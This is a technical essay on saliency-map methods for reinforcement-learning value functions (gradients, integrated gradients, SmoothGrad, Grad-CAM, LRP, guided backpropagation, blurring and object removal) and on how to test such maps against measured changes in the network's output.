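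Each integrated-gradients entry need not match the effect of removing that input alone. The two agree in the example only because V is the sum of a coin term and an enemy term. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an observation of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first input and nothing to the second, yet setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1. A critic may well contain such interactions, for instance if a key has value only when there is a door to open.

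Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the map's entries add up to roughly the output. A black image usually works for a classifier, but a critic may not give a black screen a value near 0. If V were 15 for the observation and 12 for the black screen, the map would account for only the difference of 3. The formula also works on a hidden layer's activations instead of pixels, as in a study of a CoinRun agent. The baseline is then a set of activations.

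Much of the case for integrated gradients rests on axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a path, only the one that uses a straight line always gives equal attributions to inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds similar proofs and says that completeness makes the size and sign of the entries meaningful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that these results strengthen the case for the method, but points out that each fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. No such theorem can establish that a pixel's entry predicts the result of an experiment on that pixel.

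### SmoothGrad as a regression

Plain gradient maps are often speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues suggest this is because the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny changes in the input. When they gradually added imperceptible noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph, the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. They also allow that the speckle may describe the network correctly. A small-step check can settle part of this question, because speckle that passes the check comes from V rather than the code.

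SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the observation:

SG(s) = (1/n)·Σ ∇V(s + g_k)

Each g_k is a new sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues chose a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

SG(s) averages the gradients of V over noisy copies of s. This equals the gradient of the averaged V, so SG(s)·u should match a central difference of that average. To compute the difference, the same n noise patterns are added to s + h·u and s − h·u, V is averaged at each end, and the second average is subtracted from the first and the result divided by 2h. With 50 copies, this takes 100 forward passes per direction. Both ends need the same patterns because fresh noise would add a random difference between the averages, which dividing by 2h would magnify.

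SmoothGrad also has a counterpart that uses no small steps, a linear regression of V on the noisy inputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that SmoothGrad converges to the regression's coefficients with enough samples. The regression is a version of LIME, which explains a network by fitting a simple model to its outputs around one input.

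The proof is short for a single pixel. Let p(g) be the density of the noise, which satisfies p′(g) = −g·p(g)/σ². Integrating by parts gives

E[V′(x + g)] = −∫ V(x + g)·p′(g) dg = E[g·V(x + g)]/σ²

The noise g has mean zero and variance σ², so E[g·V(x + g)] is the covariance of the noise with V, and dividing it by σ² gives the slope of the least-squares line. The noise is independent across pixels, so each pixel's coefficient has the same form. SmoothGrad therefore gives the least-squares linear fit to V's response to visible random changes.

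Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small networks, with ten units per hidden layer and tables of 2, 11 or 15 features, and the two methods came close with only 100 noisy inputs. Game frames need many more. If V is roughly linear over the width of the noise, the error in each coefficient estimated from n runs is about |g|/√n, where g is now the gradient, while a typical coefficient among N pixels has size |g|/√N. An Atari agent has 28,224 inputs, so 28,224 runs leave errors as large as the typical coefficient. Reducing the errors to 10 per cent of that size takes about 2.8 million runs, so the comparison with shared noise patterns is far more practical.

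The width of the noise decides which changes the map describes. In the two-input example, the coin's average slope is 2 times the chance that noise pushes its brightness below 0.5, and the enemy's is −0.5 times the chance that its brightness stays above 0.2:

| Noise width σ | Coin | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | −0.33 |

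At the noise widths that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, the saturated coin stays almost dark in the saliency map. Wider noise makes it visible, but at a width of 0.4, about 40 per cent of the noisy copies have a coin brighter than the maximum pixel value of 1. V may mean little at such inputs, because the network never saw them in training. Clipping the pixels back into range avoids this problem, but the noise is then no longer Gaussian, so the link with regression no longer holds. Wide noise has one clear benefit. Agarwal and colleagues show that an upper bound on the difference between the maps of two nearby observations shrinks as the noise width σ grows.

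### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a convolutional layer, which are grids of activations A^k, one grid per filter. It averages the slope of V over the Z cells of each grid to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted grids:

α_k = (1/Z)·Σ ∂V/∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ α_k·A^k)

The program then enlarges L to the size of the frame. The slopes are taken with respect to activations, so the check should change activations rather than pixels. To check the weight α_k, the tester adds h to every cell of grid k, runs the remaining layers, and does the same with −h. The difference in V divided by 2h·Z should equal α_k.

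Grad-CAM's finished map has no matching measured change. A first-order estimate of the effect of clearing one cell would use the slope at that cell, but Grad-CAM uses the average slope over the grid. Suppose a filter responds to the ball in Breakout, and V has a slope of +1 where the ball is about to hit the paddle and −1 where it is about to be lost. If the grid had only these two cells, the weight would be 0 and the ball would not appear on the map, even though it affects V at both positions.

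The final ReLU, which keeps the evidence for a class in a classifier, causes another problem in a critic because it removes whatever lowers the value estimate V. An enemy detected by a filter with a negative weight can therefore appear as dark as the empty background.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers have also used for maps of Breakout agents, starts with the output V and passes it backwards as "relevance". Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij, the activation of i times the weight between them:

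R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj)·R_j

ε-LRP adds a small ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Apart from the effect of ε, each unit passes on all the relevance it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. A fair check is therefore whether the input relevances add up to V(s), since there is no reason for the relevance of a single input to equal a slope.

In the two-input example, V = 0.8 is the sum of the constant 1, 0 from the coin's unit and −0.2 from the enemy's unit. The enemy's unit has an input of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so its −0.2 splits into −0.3 for the enemy's brightness and +0.1 for the unit's constant. The inputs get (0, −0.3) and the constants get 1.1, for a total of 0.8. The inputs' scores equal gradient times input. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that ε-LRP and gradient times input are equivalent for ReLU networks without biases.

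A program may leave the constants out of the denominators so that the inputs account for the whole of V. In the example, only the enemy's unit then has a contribution, so it receives all 0.8 and passes it to the enemy. The resulting map, (0, 0.8), conserves the total but marks the enemy as the only source of value, even though brightening the enemy lowers V.

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a deeper objection with two networks that compute the same function:

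f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At the input (3, 1), f and g both return 1. With the constants left out of the denominators, LRP gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. A finite difference depends only on inputs and outputs, so it is the same for both networks and cannot match both LRP maps. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do not have this problem, since they depend only on the function.

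### Guided backpropagation

Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal R arriving at a ReLU unit if the unit is off. Guided backpropagation also blocks R if it is negative. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) write the rule in this form in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* and compare it with DeconvNet, an older method that blocks R only if it is negative.

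In the two-input example, the signal reaching the enemy's unit is −0.5, so guided backpropagation drops it and gives the enemy 0. The measured slope is −0.5. The result would be different if the network computed the same values in another way. For brightness between 0 and 1, V is also equal to

0.6 − ReLU(1 − 2·x1) + 0.5·ReLU(1 − x2) − 0.5·ReLU(0.2 − x2)

This version contains a unit that responds to darkness at the enemy's position and raises V. At x2 = 0.6 the unit is on and its signal of +0.5 passes through, so the enemy is assigned −0.5, the correct slope. Whether an enemy appears in the saliency map can therefore depend on whether the network detects the enemy's presence or its absence, and no experiment on the screen can distinguish the two.

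Guided backpropagation code can still be tested with finite differences. The method returns the exact gradient of an altered network in which every unit that receives a negative backward signal stays fixed at its current output. A programmer can freeze those units, change each pixel slightly, and compare the resulting changes in output with the saliency map. A match would confirm that the code is correct, but it would not show how V responds in the unaltered network.

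Dueling networks allow another comparison because V is the mean of the Q-values. The average of the Q-values' gradient maps must therefore equal the gradient map of V. The same holds for gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad with shared noise. It need not hold for guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals separately for each output.

### The argument that guided maps reconstruct the image

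Guided maps are popular because they look sharp, but Nie and colleagues argue that the sharpness comes largely from the image itself. Their theorem concerns a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and a fully connected output. For any small patch of the image, the active filters are those whose weights point roughly in the patch's direction. Averaging these weights cancels everything at right angles to the patch and leaves a copy of the patch. Ordinary backpropagation first multiplies each filter's weights by an output weight that is as often negative as positive, so the copies cancel too and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive output weights, so the copies add up to an approximate image.

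The paper credits Leon Sixt with finding an error in the proof of this theorem, but its experiments don't depend on the proof. With 256 random filters, the guided map of a cat photograph was recognisable, while the plain gradient was noise. In VGG-16, a large trained image classifier, guided maps hardly changed when Nie and colleagues switched from one class output to another, and they confirmed this by measuring distances between maps for 10,000 images. When an imperceptible change to a panda photograph made the network misclassify it, the gradient map changed markedly but the guided map stayed almost the same. Replacing the trained fully connected layers with random ones also made little difference to the guided maps.

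This last result would be a serious problem for value functions. A dueling network computes V and the advantages in separate streams of fully connected layers, so a map that does not depend on those layers cannot show which inputs affect V in particular.

Adebayo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by randomising the weights of trained classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM, called Guided Grad-CAM, did not. They likened the guided maps to the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Judging the maps by eye can therefore be misleading. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed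 on absolute values, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were included.

Later work disputes how general this result is. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomised weights, in line with the original results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), however, argues that the outcome depends on the images. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed on its images, which contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, a map of its edges may look similar to a map of what matters to the network.

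Randomisation tests check whether a map depends on the weights, which is a weaker requirement than matching a measured slope. A guided map could pass every such test and still show 0 for an enemy whose measured slope is −0.5.

### The contrary claim for game-playing agents

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, claim that the edge-detector finding does not apply to agents. They trained a dueling DQN, a recurrent Q-network with attention, and two actor-critic agents, one of them recurrent. All four played Seaquest, and the dueling DQN and the simpler actor-critic agent also played Breakout. They produced saliency maps with the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and two new variants of Grad-CAM that use the guided backward pass. For several agents, they drew separate maps for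 the value and advantage streams, or for the actor and the critic.

They found the plain gradient noisy and guided backpropagation the best and most stable, meaning its highlights appeared in most frames of a video. In Seaquest, guided backpropagation maps of the value stream highlighted the oxygen bar and the collected divers.

Rosynski and colleagues' best evidence comes from debugging. An early version of their attention agent scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, about as much as a comparable agent, so its score raised no suspicion. Guided maps showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream, and only the advantage stream seemed to have learned anything. The researchers then found two mistakes in the value stream, a wrongly connected layer and a fault where the two streams merged. A finite-difference check with a small step would probably have missed both, because backpropagation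 differentiates a wrongly wired network correctly. In another agent, the gradient from output to input was zero, and they traced the problem layer by layer to bidirectional layers that had failed to learn.

These cases show that looking at gradients can reveal gross faults, but the plain gradient might have revealed the same faults, so they don't show that dropping negative signals is harmless. In the second case the plain gradient certainly could have revealed the fault, because a gradient that is zero under one rule is also zero under the other, unless values happen to cancel.

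The maps contain better evidence that guided backpropagation isn't just an edge detector. One agent had learned to stay at a certain depth and shoot at whatever came along. Its guided backpropagation map strongly marked a fish at that depth, while fish elsewhere had hardly any gradient. An edge detector would have marked similar fish alike. But the plain gradient of an actor-critic agent's critic showed the same preference, so guided backpropagation isn't needed to explain it. We also can't tell from the pattern whether the marked fish raise or lower V, or by how much.

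Rosynski and colleagues did not randomise any weights or measure how the outputs respond to changes in the screen. Their closest control was a copy of the attention agent saved after 325 episodes, when 75 per cent of its actions had been random. The finished agent had trained for 5,300 episodes. The early copy's guided map already showed faint highlights around the objects and differed little from the plain gradient. The researchers interpreted this as the start of learning, but partial reconstruction of the image would also produce highlights around objects in a barely trained network.

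Visual inspection therefore cannot support the claim that the edge-detector finding fails for agents in general. A direct test would randomise the fully connected layers of the trained agents and redraw the maps. If the fish at the agent's depth stayed bright and the others stayed dark, the difference in brightness would not come from those layers, and the guided map would be poor evidence of what the value stream had learned.

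## Blurring, occluding and removing parts of the observation

The most direct way to find out what V depends on is to visibly change part of the screen and run the network again. Researchers have blurred patches, covered them with black or grey, filled them with noise and erased whole objects. Each method compares V(s) with V(s′), where s′ is the altered observation, and requires no backpropagation.

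### The blur method

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, turned to blurring because they found the gradient maps of agents generally poor. Their actor-critic agents have a recurrent memory and receive one grey frame of 80 × 80 pixels at each step, with values from 0 to 1. To remove information around a position (i, j), the method mixes the frame I with a blurred copy A, pixel by pixel:

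I′ = (1 − M)·I + M·A

A is the whole frame blurred by a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The mask M is a Gaussian centred on (i, j) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If M is 1 at the centre, it falls to 0.61 five pixels away and 0.14 ten pixels away, so the blur fades out without leaving an edge.

The value score for that position is half the squared change in the critic's output:

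S = ½·(V(I) − V(I′))²

The actor's score has the same form, with the squared distance between two lists of logits (the numbers from which the actor computes its action probabilities). Greydanus and colleagues compute a score only at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 scores per frame. They then enlarge this grid to the size of the game screen. A map takes 257 runs of the network, compared with 6,401 for a forward difference at every pixel.

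In "Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents", Greydanus et al. chose blur over the older method of pasting in a grey square because a square adds a new colour and four edges. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, which they interpret as making the agent less certain where the ball is.

In Breakout, the critic's map was fairly dark until the agent started to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The far left of the wall then lit up and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues got better evidence from a test whose answer they knew in advance. They trained agents to imitate an expert and added a hint to each frame, a row of bright pixels at the top that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents received random pixels there. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the blur maps differed clearly in all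 three games. Blurring can therefore find a strong dependence in a known place. The test supports the actor's maps more than the critic's, because the agents were trained to match the expert's policy. It also doesn't show that a gradient map would have missed the hint pixels.

A dark region in the saliency map is hard to interpret because the method blurs only the current frame. In one Pong scene, the agent's paddle was bright and the approaching ball was dark. The paper's explanation is that the ball moves deterministically and needs little attention from frame to frame. But the agent's memory of earlier frames was intact, so V may have depended heavily on the ball's position as inferred from those frames. Blurring the ball in the last ten frames and rerunning the network from the first of them would show whether the ball was unimportant to V or its position was stored in memory.

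Such reruns need the right memory, which is easy to get wrong. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an xaitk-saliency notebook that reimplements the blur method for the same Breakout agent, stores each screen with the memory left by the previous screen. When it computes a map, however, it combines the screen with the memory from the previous entry, which is one step too old. The original and blurred runs share this memory, so the comparison is consistent, but it measures how blurring changes V for a combination of screen and memory that never occurred in the game.

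### Is the blur score a finite difference?

Greydanus and colleagues interpret the change in output as a finite-difference estimate of the slope along the line from I to I′, and their score as proportional to the square of that slope. They make the argument for the actor, but the value score has the same form. With d = I′ − I for the change in the pixels, the finite difference would be

(V(I + d) − V(I)) / |d|

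Squaring removes the sign of the change in V, so a blur that lowers V by 0.3 and one that raises it by 0.3 both score 0.045. The documentation of xaitk-saliency warns that the map does not distinguish positive from negative effects. Squaring also exaggerates differences, because a change five times as large gets 25 times the score. For comparing the map with a gradient, it is better to save V(I′) − V(I) itself.

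The score also isn't divided by |d|, which varies a great deal across a frame. Blurring leaves a uniform area unchanged, so d and the score are both zero there, whatever the gradient. For an object on a uniform background, tripling the contrast triples d. If V is equally steep along both changes, the higher-contrast object scores nine times as much. The proportionality therefore holds only among patches whose pixels change by the same amount.

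Finally, the step is large. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels leaves a single bright pixel on a black background with 1/(2π·9), or 1.8 per cent, of its brightness. The blur therefore almost completely removes a tiny ball, but it barely changes the middle of a large block of one colour.

The same paper contains a change that is nearly small enough for a finite-difference check. To see when memory matters, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory vector by 1 per cent and measured how much the policy changed. The effect peaked just before the ball reached the paddle in Pong and Breakout, although they caution that the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The corresponding check on the critic would compare the change in V with −0.01·(∂V/∂c)·c, where c is the memory vector.

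Their main argument against gradients is that moving an image along its gradient tends to produce something unlike a real image, while a blur is a meaningful change. But using a gradient map doesn't require moving the image that way. The gradient g contains the slope of V in every direction, including the direction d of the blur, so the predicted effect of the blur is g·d. The fair comparison is therefore between g·d and the actual change, V(I′) − V(I), for each of the 256 patches. This takes one backward pass beyond the runs already made. Comparing the brightness of the gradient and blur maps is not a substitute, since the two would differ even if V were linear.

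The paper's opening figure offers only a visual comparison between a gradient map and a blur map of an actor-critic agent, and the blur map is easier to read. The code is in a notebook with the same title as the paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, 2017), which draws both maps for one Breakout frame. It squares the critic's gradient at every pixel and multiplies the result by a "fudge factor" of 15, while the critic's blur map gets a factor of 100. The notebook gives no agreement score, and Greydanus describes it as a quick comparison on the page that accompanies the code, *visualize atari* (2017). Some of the difference between the maps comes from the display, because enlarging the blur map's 256 scores gives a smooth picture whatever the network does. The figure is good evidence of which map is easier to read, but it cannot show which describes V more accurately.

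### When a large change and a gradient must agree

For a smooth V, the Taylor series in many dimensions is

V(s + d) − V(s) = g·d + ½·dᵀHd + …

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of V, so H_ij is the rate at which the slope for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. If the curvature between the original and altered observations never exceeds C in magnitude, the prediction g·d differs from the actual change in V by at most ½·C·|d|². The prediction is therefore close to the actual change when d is small or V is nearly linear in the direction of d. Its accuracy can differ between objects in the same frame.

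In a ReLU network, g·d is exact for a change of any size that crosses no kink. If the change crosses one, the error is the jump in slope times the distance travelled past the kink. The agents of Greydanus and colleagues are smoother, because their network code, as copied in xaitk-saliency, uses exponential linear units, which bend gradually where a ReLU has a corner. For these agents, the error comes from curvature instead.

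The gradient is most misleading under saturation. In the earlier example, V = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2·x1) − 0.5·ReLU(x2 − 0.2), suppose the coin's brightness x1 is 0.9 and the enemy's brightness x2 is 0.6. Removing the coin lowers V by 1.0, although the slope with respect to x1 is 0. The slope changes by 2 at a kink 0.4 below the coin's present brightness, so the gradient's error is 2·(0.9 − 0.4) = 1.0. For the enemy, the same rule gives an error of 0.5·(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1, which is the difference between the predicted rise of 0.3 and the actual rise of 0.2.

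Interactions between pixels cause another kind of error, which tests that change one pixel at a time can miss. Suppose a key is useful only if there is a door, so V = x1·x2, and both inputs are 1. Each slope is 1, and removing either the key or the door alone lowers V by 1, as the gradient predicts. Removing both also lowers V by 1, but the gradient predicts a drop of 2. The missing term is H_12·d1·d2 = 1·(−1)·(−1) = 1. A blur changes hundreds of pixels together, so its effect can disagree with the gradient's prediction even if every single-pixel test agrees.

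Removing one feature at a time can also miss redundant features. If either of two coins is enough and V = min(1, x1 + x2), then at x1 = x2 = 1 both partial derivatives are zero, and removing either coin alone leaves V at 1. V drops to 0 only when both are removed.

### A sweep over step sizes

A single large change shows whether the gradient's prediction fails, but not how far it holds. Changing the input by gradually larger amounts answers that. In the coin and enemy example, dimming each object by h gives these values:

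| h | V with dimmer coin | Average slope | V with dimmer enemy | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.85 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.0 | −0.33 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.11 | | |

The average slope is the fall in V divided by the step h. For both objects, it equals the derivative up to a step of 0.4 and differs from it beyond that, so the gradient no longer describes the network at larger steps.

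For a real agent, choose a change d, such as the blur of one patch or the removal of one object, and apply only a fraction t of it. With the blur method this just means multiplying the mask M by t. Then plot

R(t) = (V(s + t·d) − V(s)) / t

against t. If V is smooth, R(t) = g·d + (t/2)·dᵀHd + … . At small t, the curve gives the small-step check along d. The initial steepness of the curve measures curvature, and its height at t = 1 is the full effect of the change. One plot therefore connects the test of the code with the test of the map's usefulness.

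Suppose g·d is −0.5 and dᵀHd is 1. The prediction is then off by 10 per cent at t = 0.1, when the object is still nine-tenths visible. A gradient that is accurate only for such small t is a poor guide to the effect of the object's presence, whereas one that stays accurate up to t = 0.8 predicts nearly all of that effect well. Testing ten values of t at each of the 256 blur positions takes 2,560 runs, which is manageable for a few dozen frames.

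Checking the whole curve is more reliable than checking only its endpoint, because R(1) can equal g·d by accident if V first bends upwards and then downwards. The gradient would then pass a comparison made only at full removal. Where g·d is close to zero, as for the coin, a percentage error is useless, so the error should be compared with the largest change in V anywhere on the curve.

### Black, grey, noise and blur

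The choice of replacement affects the result as much as the size of the patch. Occlusion slides a square of one colour across the screen and records how far the output falls. The coin and enemy example gives a different map for every filling:

| Replacement | Coin at 0.9 | Enemy at 0.6 | Empty spot where an enemy could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −1.0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
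| Random brightness, on average | −0.25 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| Blur, one-pixel object on black | −0.97 | +0.2 | 0 |

The entries are changes in V. Painting the coin grey leaves its unit saturated, so the coin seems not to matter. Painting the empty spot grey creates something like a faint enemy there, which lowers V. Black suits most Atari games because their background is nearly black, but it cannot show whether an empty space or a black object matters. In their benchmark of such methods, Huber and colleagues found that each map shows an agent's sensitivity only to the type of change that produced it, even when that change was a blur.

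Adding noise to a patch can mean replacing its pixels with random values, which removes what was there and adds texture, or adding small random numbers to them, which disturbs the object but keeps it. The second version is closely related to the gradient. If the noise on each pixel is independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average change in V is about ½·σ²·Σ H_ii, since the first-order effects cancel, and the average squared change is about σ²·Σ g_i². The right way to confirm a map of squared gradients patch by patch is therefore to use weak added noise with a squared score, rather than blurring. Huber and colleagues call the blur method Noise Sensitivity, although it adds no random numbers.

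### Removing whole objects

Players think in objects, and a square patch may cover half a ghost and three pellets. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, therefore remove one object at a time. They find objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and looks for the best fit. They paint over the object in the background colour to get s_o, and define its saliency as

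w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

A positive w marks a "good" object, which adds to the expected reward, and a negative w marks a "bad" one, whose removal raises that reward. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the same definition. Both papers start from the first-order Taylor expansion of Q, whose coefficients are the pixel gradient, but switch to removing objects because a derivative with respect to an object is hard to define. The gradient can still be used to estimate the effect of removal, since to first order w equals −g·d, where g is the gradient of Q and d is the change in the pixels from painting the object over.

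Keeping the sign lets researchers predict the direction of a change before measuring it. *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020) gives such predictions for Ms. Pac-Man. Removing a pellet, a cherry or an edible ghost should lower Q, as removing the coin lowers V in the two-input example, and removing a dangerous ghost should raise Q. A squared blur score couldn't test these predictions because it has no sign. Comparing signs across papers requires care, because Sundar's master's thesis *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2018), which extends the method, subtracts in the opposite order, so a negative number there marks an object that supports the action.

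Iyer and colleagues say their method needs 2k runs of the network for k objects, but k + 1 are enough, since Q(s, a) is the same for every object. The saved runs could provide some of the runs needed to remove objects in pairs and look for redundancy. With 20 objects, there are 190 pairs.

Erasing an object from only part of an agent's input can spoil the measurement. The agents in this study take four frames as input, so erasing a ghost from only the newest frame shows the network a ghost that has just vanished, which is different from a maze without one. Some agents also receive "object channels", grids that contain 1 wherever the object recogniser has found a given type of object. For these agents, an object remains partly present until its channel is cleared too.

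Sundar argues for objects as the unit of analysis using an experiment on adversarial noise, a faint disturbance that changes the agent's choice. As the permitted strength ε shrank, the noise in the images appeared only on game objects. This is weaker support than it seems, because in the thesis's formula every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same ε. Reducing ε therefore makes the pattern fainter everywhere without confining it to objects. Rounding or the display may have caused the effect. Comparing Σ g_i² over object pixels and background pixels would be a more direct test.

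Iyer and colleagues also asked 40 people to predict Ms. Pac-Man's next move. Those who saw object maps were right 58.0 per cent of the time and those who saw screenshots 56.5 per cent, not a significant difference. In one scene, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected the agent to go left for a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards the pellets. Such studies measure whether a map helps people, which a faithful map may not do.

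### Changes specific to the chosen action

A large change in V may be irrelevant to why an agent chose a particular action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which White's best move is to place a bishop where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the manoeuvre, but removing it changes the value of the position enormously, so methods based on V or Q highlight it.

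Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the Q-values into proportions that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

with the sum over all actions b. If â is the chosen action, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â) measures how much the altered state s′ weakens the preference for it. Next, SARFA leaves out â and computes the same proportions among the other actions, before and after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of the difference between two distributions, shows how much those have shifted. It enters through K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing. The score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

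S = 2·K·Δp / (K + Δp)

An invented example with three actions shows the effect. The Q-values are 2, 1 and 0, and the agent picks the action worth 2:

| Feature removed | New Q-values | Change in the best Q-value | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects all actions equally | −7, −8, −9 | −9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Supports only the chosen action | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Holds back the third action | 2, 1, 3 | +1 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

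Adding the same number to every Q-value multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels in P. A dueling network adds V to every Q-value in this way, so SARFA depends only on the advantages and cannot be used to check a saliency map of V. Although the white queen counts as a distraction in a map of the move, a correct map of V would highlight it.

A small-step version of SARFA would test the gradient of P(s, â) with respect to the pixels, which backpropagation can compute. This is because, for a small change, D shrinks with the square of the step, so K approaches 1 and S approaches 2·Δp.

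The method also has weaknesses. Its exponentials depend on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying all rewards by ten changes the scores without changing which action is best. If an agent had only two actions, 0.04 apart in value like the best two in the Seaquest network, removing a feature that accounts for the whole difference would give a Δp of only 0.01. A feature that counts against the chosen action makes Δp negative, which is outside the score's intended range of 0 to 1. The appendix of Huber and colleagues prints K as the divergence itself, which would reverse its effect, so the original paper is the safer source for the formula.

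Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who solved 72 per cent of puzzles with SARFA maps, 57 per cent with no map, 41 per cent with maps from the blur paper's scoring and 25 per cent with object-removal maps. The accompanying text contradicts these figures by describing the object-removal maps as marginally better than none. The result concerns which pieces help a person find a move, and a map of V is of little use for that.

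### Inputs unlike anything in training

A common objection to all these methods is that the altered screens are unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's output for a Pong screen without a paddle may be arbitrary, so a large change in V may reflect the unfamiliar screen rather than the importance of the paddle. Puri and colleagues list this among the limits of SARFA, and in chess they never remove a king because the resulting position would be illegal.

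V(s′) − V(s) correctly measures how the network's value output responds to a grey square, whatever the network was trained on. The objection applies when someone interprets that response as the object's contribution to V during ordinary play.

Gradients also have this problem, since even a step of 10⁻⁶ in a random direction leads slightly away from the set of real game frames. If a corner of the screen is black in every training frame, the training data does not directly constrain how V changes with brightness there. A saliency map could mark that corner and a small-step check would confirm it, but the result would have no bearing on anything the agent encounters.

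One response from image classification is to retrain the model on altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that a benchmark of this kind found several attribution methods performed close to random rankings, and that later work showed how filling with a fixed value can confound evaluations. Retraining an agent takes a lot of compute (Greydanus and colleagues trained each policy on 40 million frames), and it produces a different model from the one being explained. A retrained critic may have learned to use other cues, so its output when the ball is removed can't establish how the original critic used the ball.

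The same later work led to methods whose replacements resemble real images, such as ROAD. Sundar creates such replacements by inpainting, which fills the hole left by an object from its edges inwards with weighted averages of the surrounding pixels. In a game with flat backgrounds, the result can look exactly like a real frame. For example, a Ms. Pac-Man corridor with one pellet erased looks as it would if the player had eaten the pellet.

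An edited observation can look realistic and still carry unintended information. In experiments by Greydanus and colleagues, some partly trained agents seemed to use cleared corridors as a clue to Ms. Pac-Man's position, so erasing a pellet might change V by suggesting that she is somewhere else.

Edits that are meaningful in the game reduce the problem further. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an agent sees a battlefield as a set of layers, one for each property. The experimenters remove a tank by setting its pixels in the tank layer to zero, turn a friend into an enemy by moving its pixels between layers, or change its hit points by 30 per cent. The agent could well have encountered a weakened tank in training. Hit points also vary by degrees, so changing them suits a sweep over step sizes better than making a ghost half transparent. The surest way to get a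 realistic screen is to change the state of the game and let the game draw the screen, as in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019).

When no realistic edit is available, the experimenter can estimate how much of the effect comes from the replacement. Repeating the removal with black, blur and inpainting shows whether the sign and rough size of the change in V stay the same. Applying the same replacement to many patches of empty background shows how much V changes when no object is removed. If a grey square over the ball changes V by 0.3 and a grey square over empty floor typically changes it by 0.25, the square itself may well cause most of the effect.

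## Measuring agreement between a map and measured changes

A saliency map and an experiment's results must be in the same units to be compared. A gradient is in units of V per unit of brightness, while the effect of removing an object is in units of V. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) illustrates the difference with the function sin(X1) + cos(X2). At X1 = X2 = 0, the slopes are 1 and 0, but the two terms contribute 0 and 1 to the output, so the two measures rank the inputs in opposite orders.

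For a gradient g and a pixel change d, the predicted change in V is the dot product p = g·d, and the measured change is m = V(s + d) − V(s). A check computes p and m for each d tried, giving two lists to compare.

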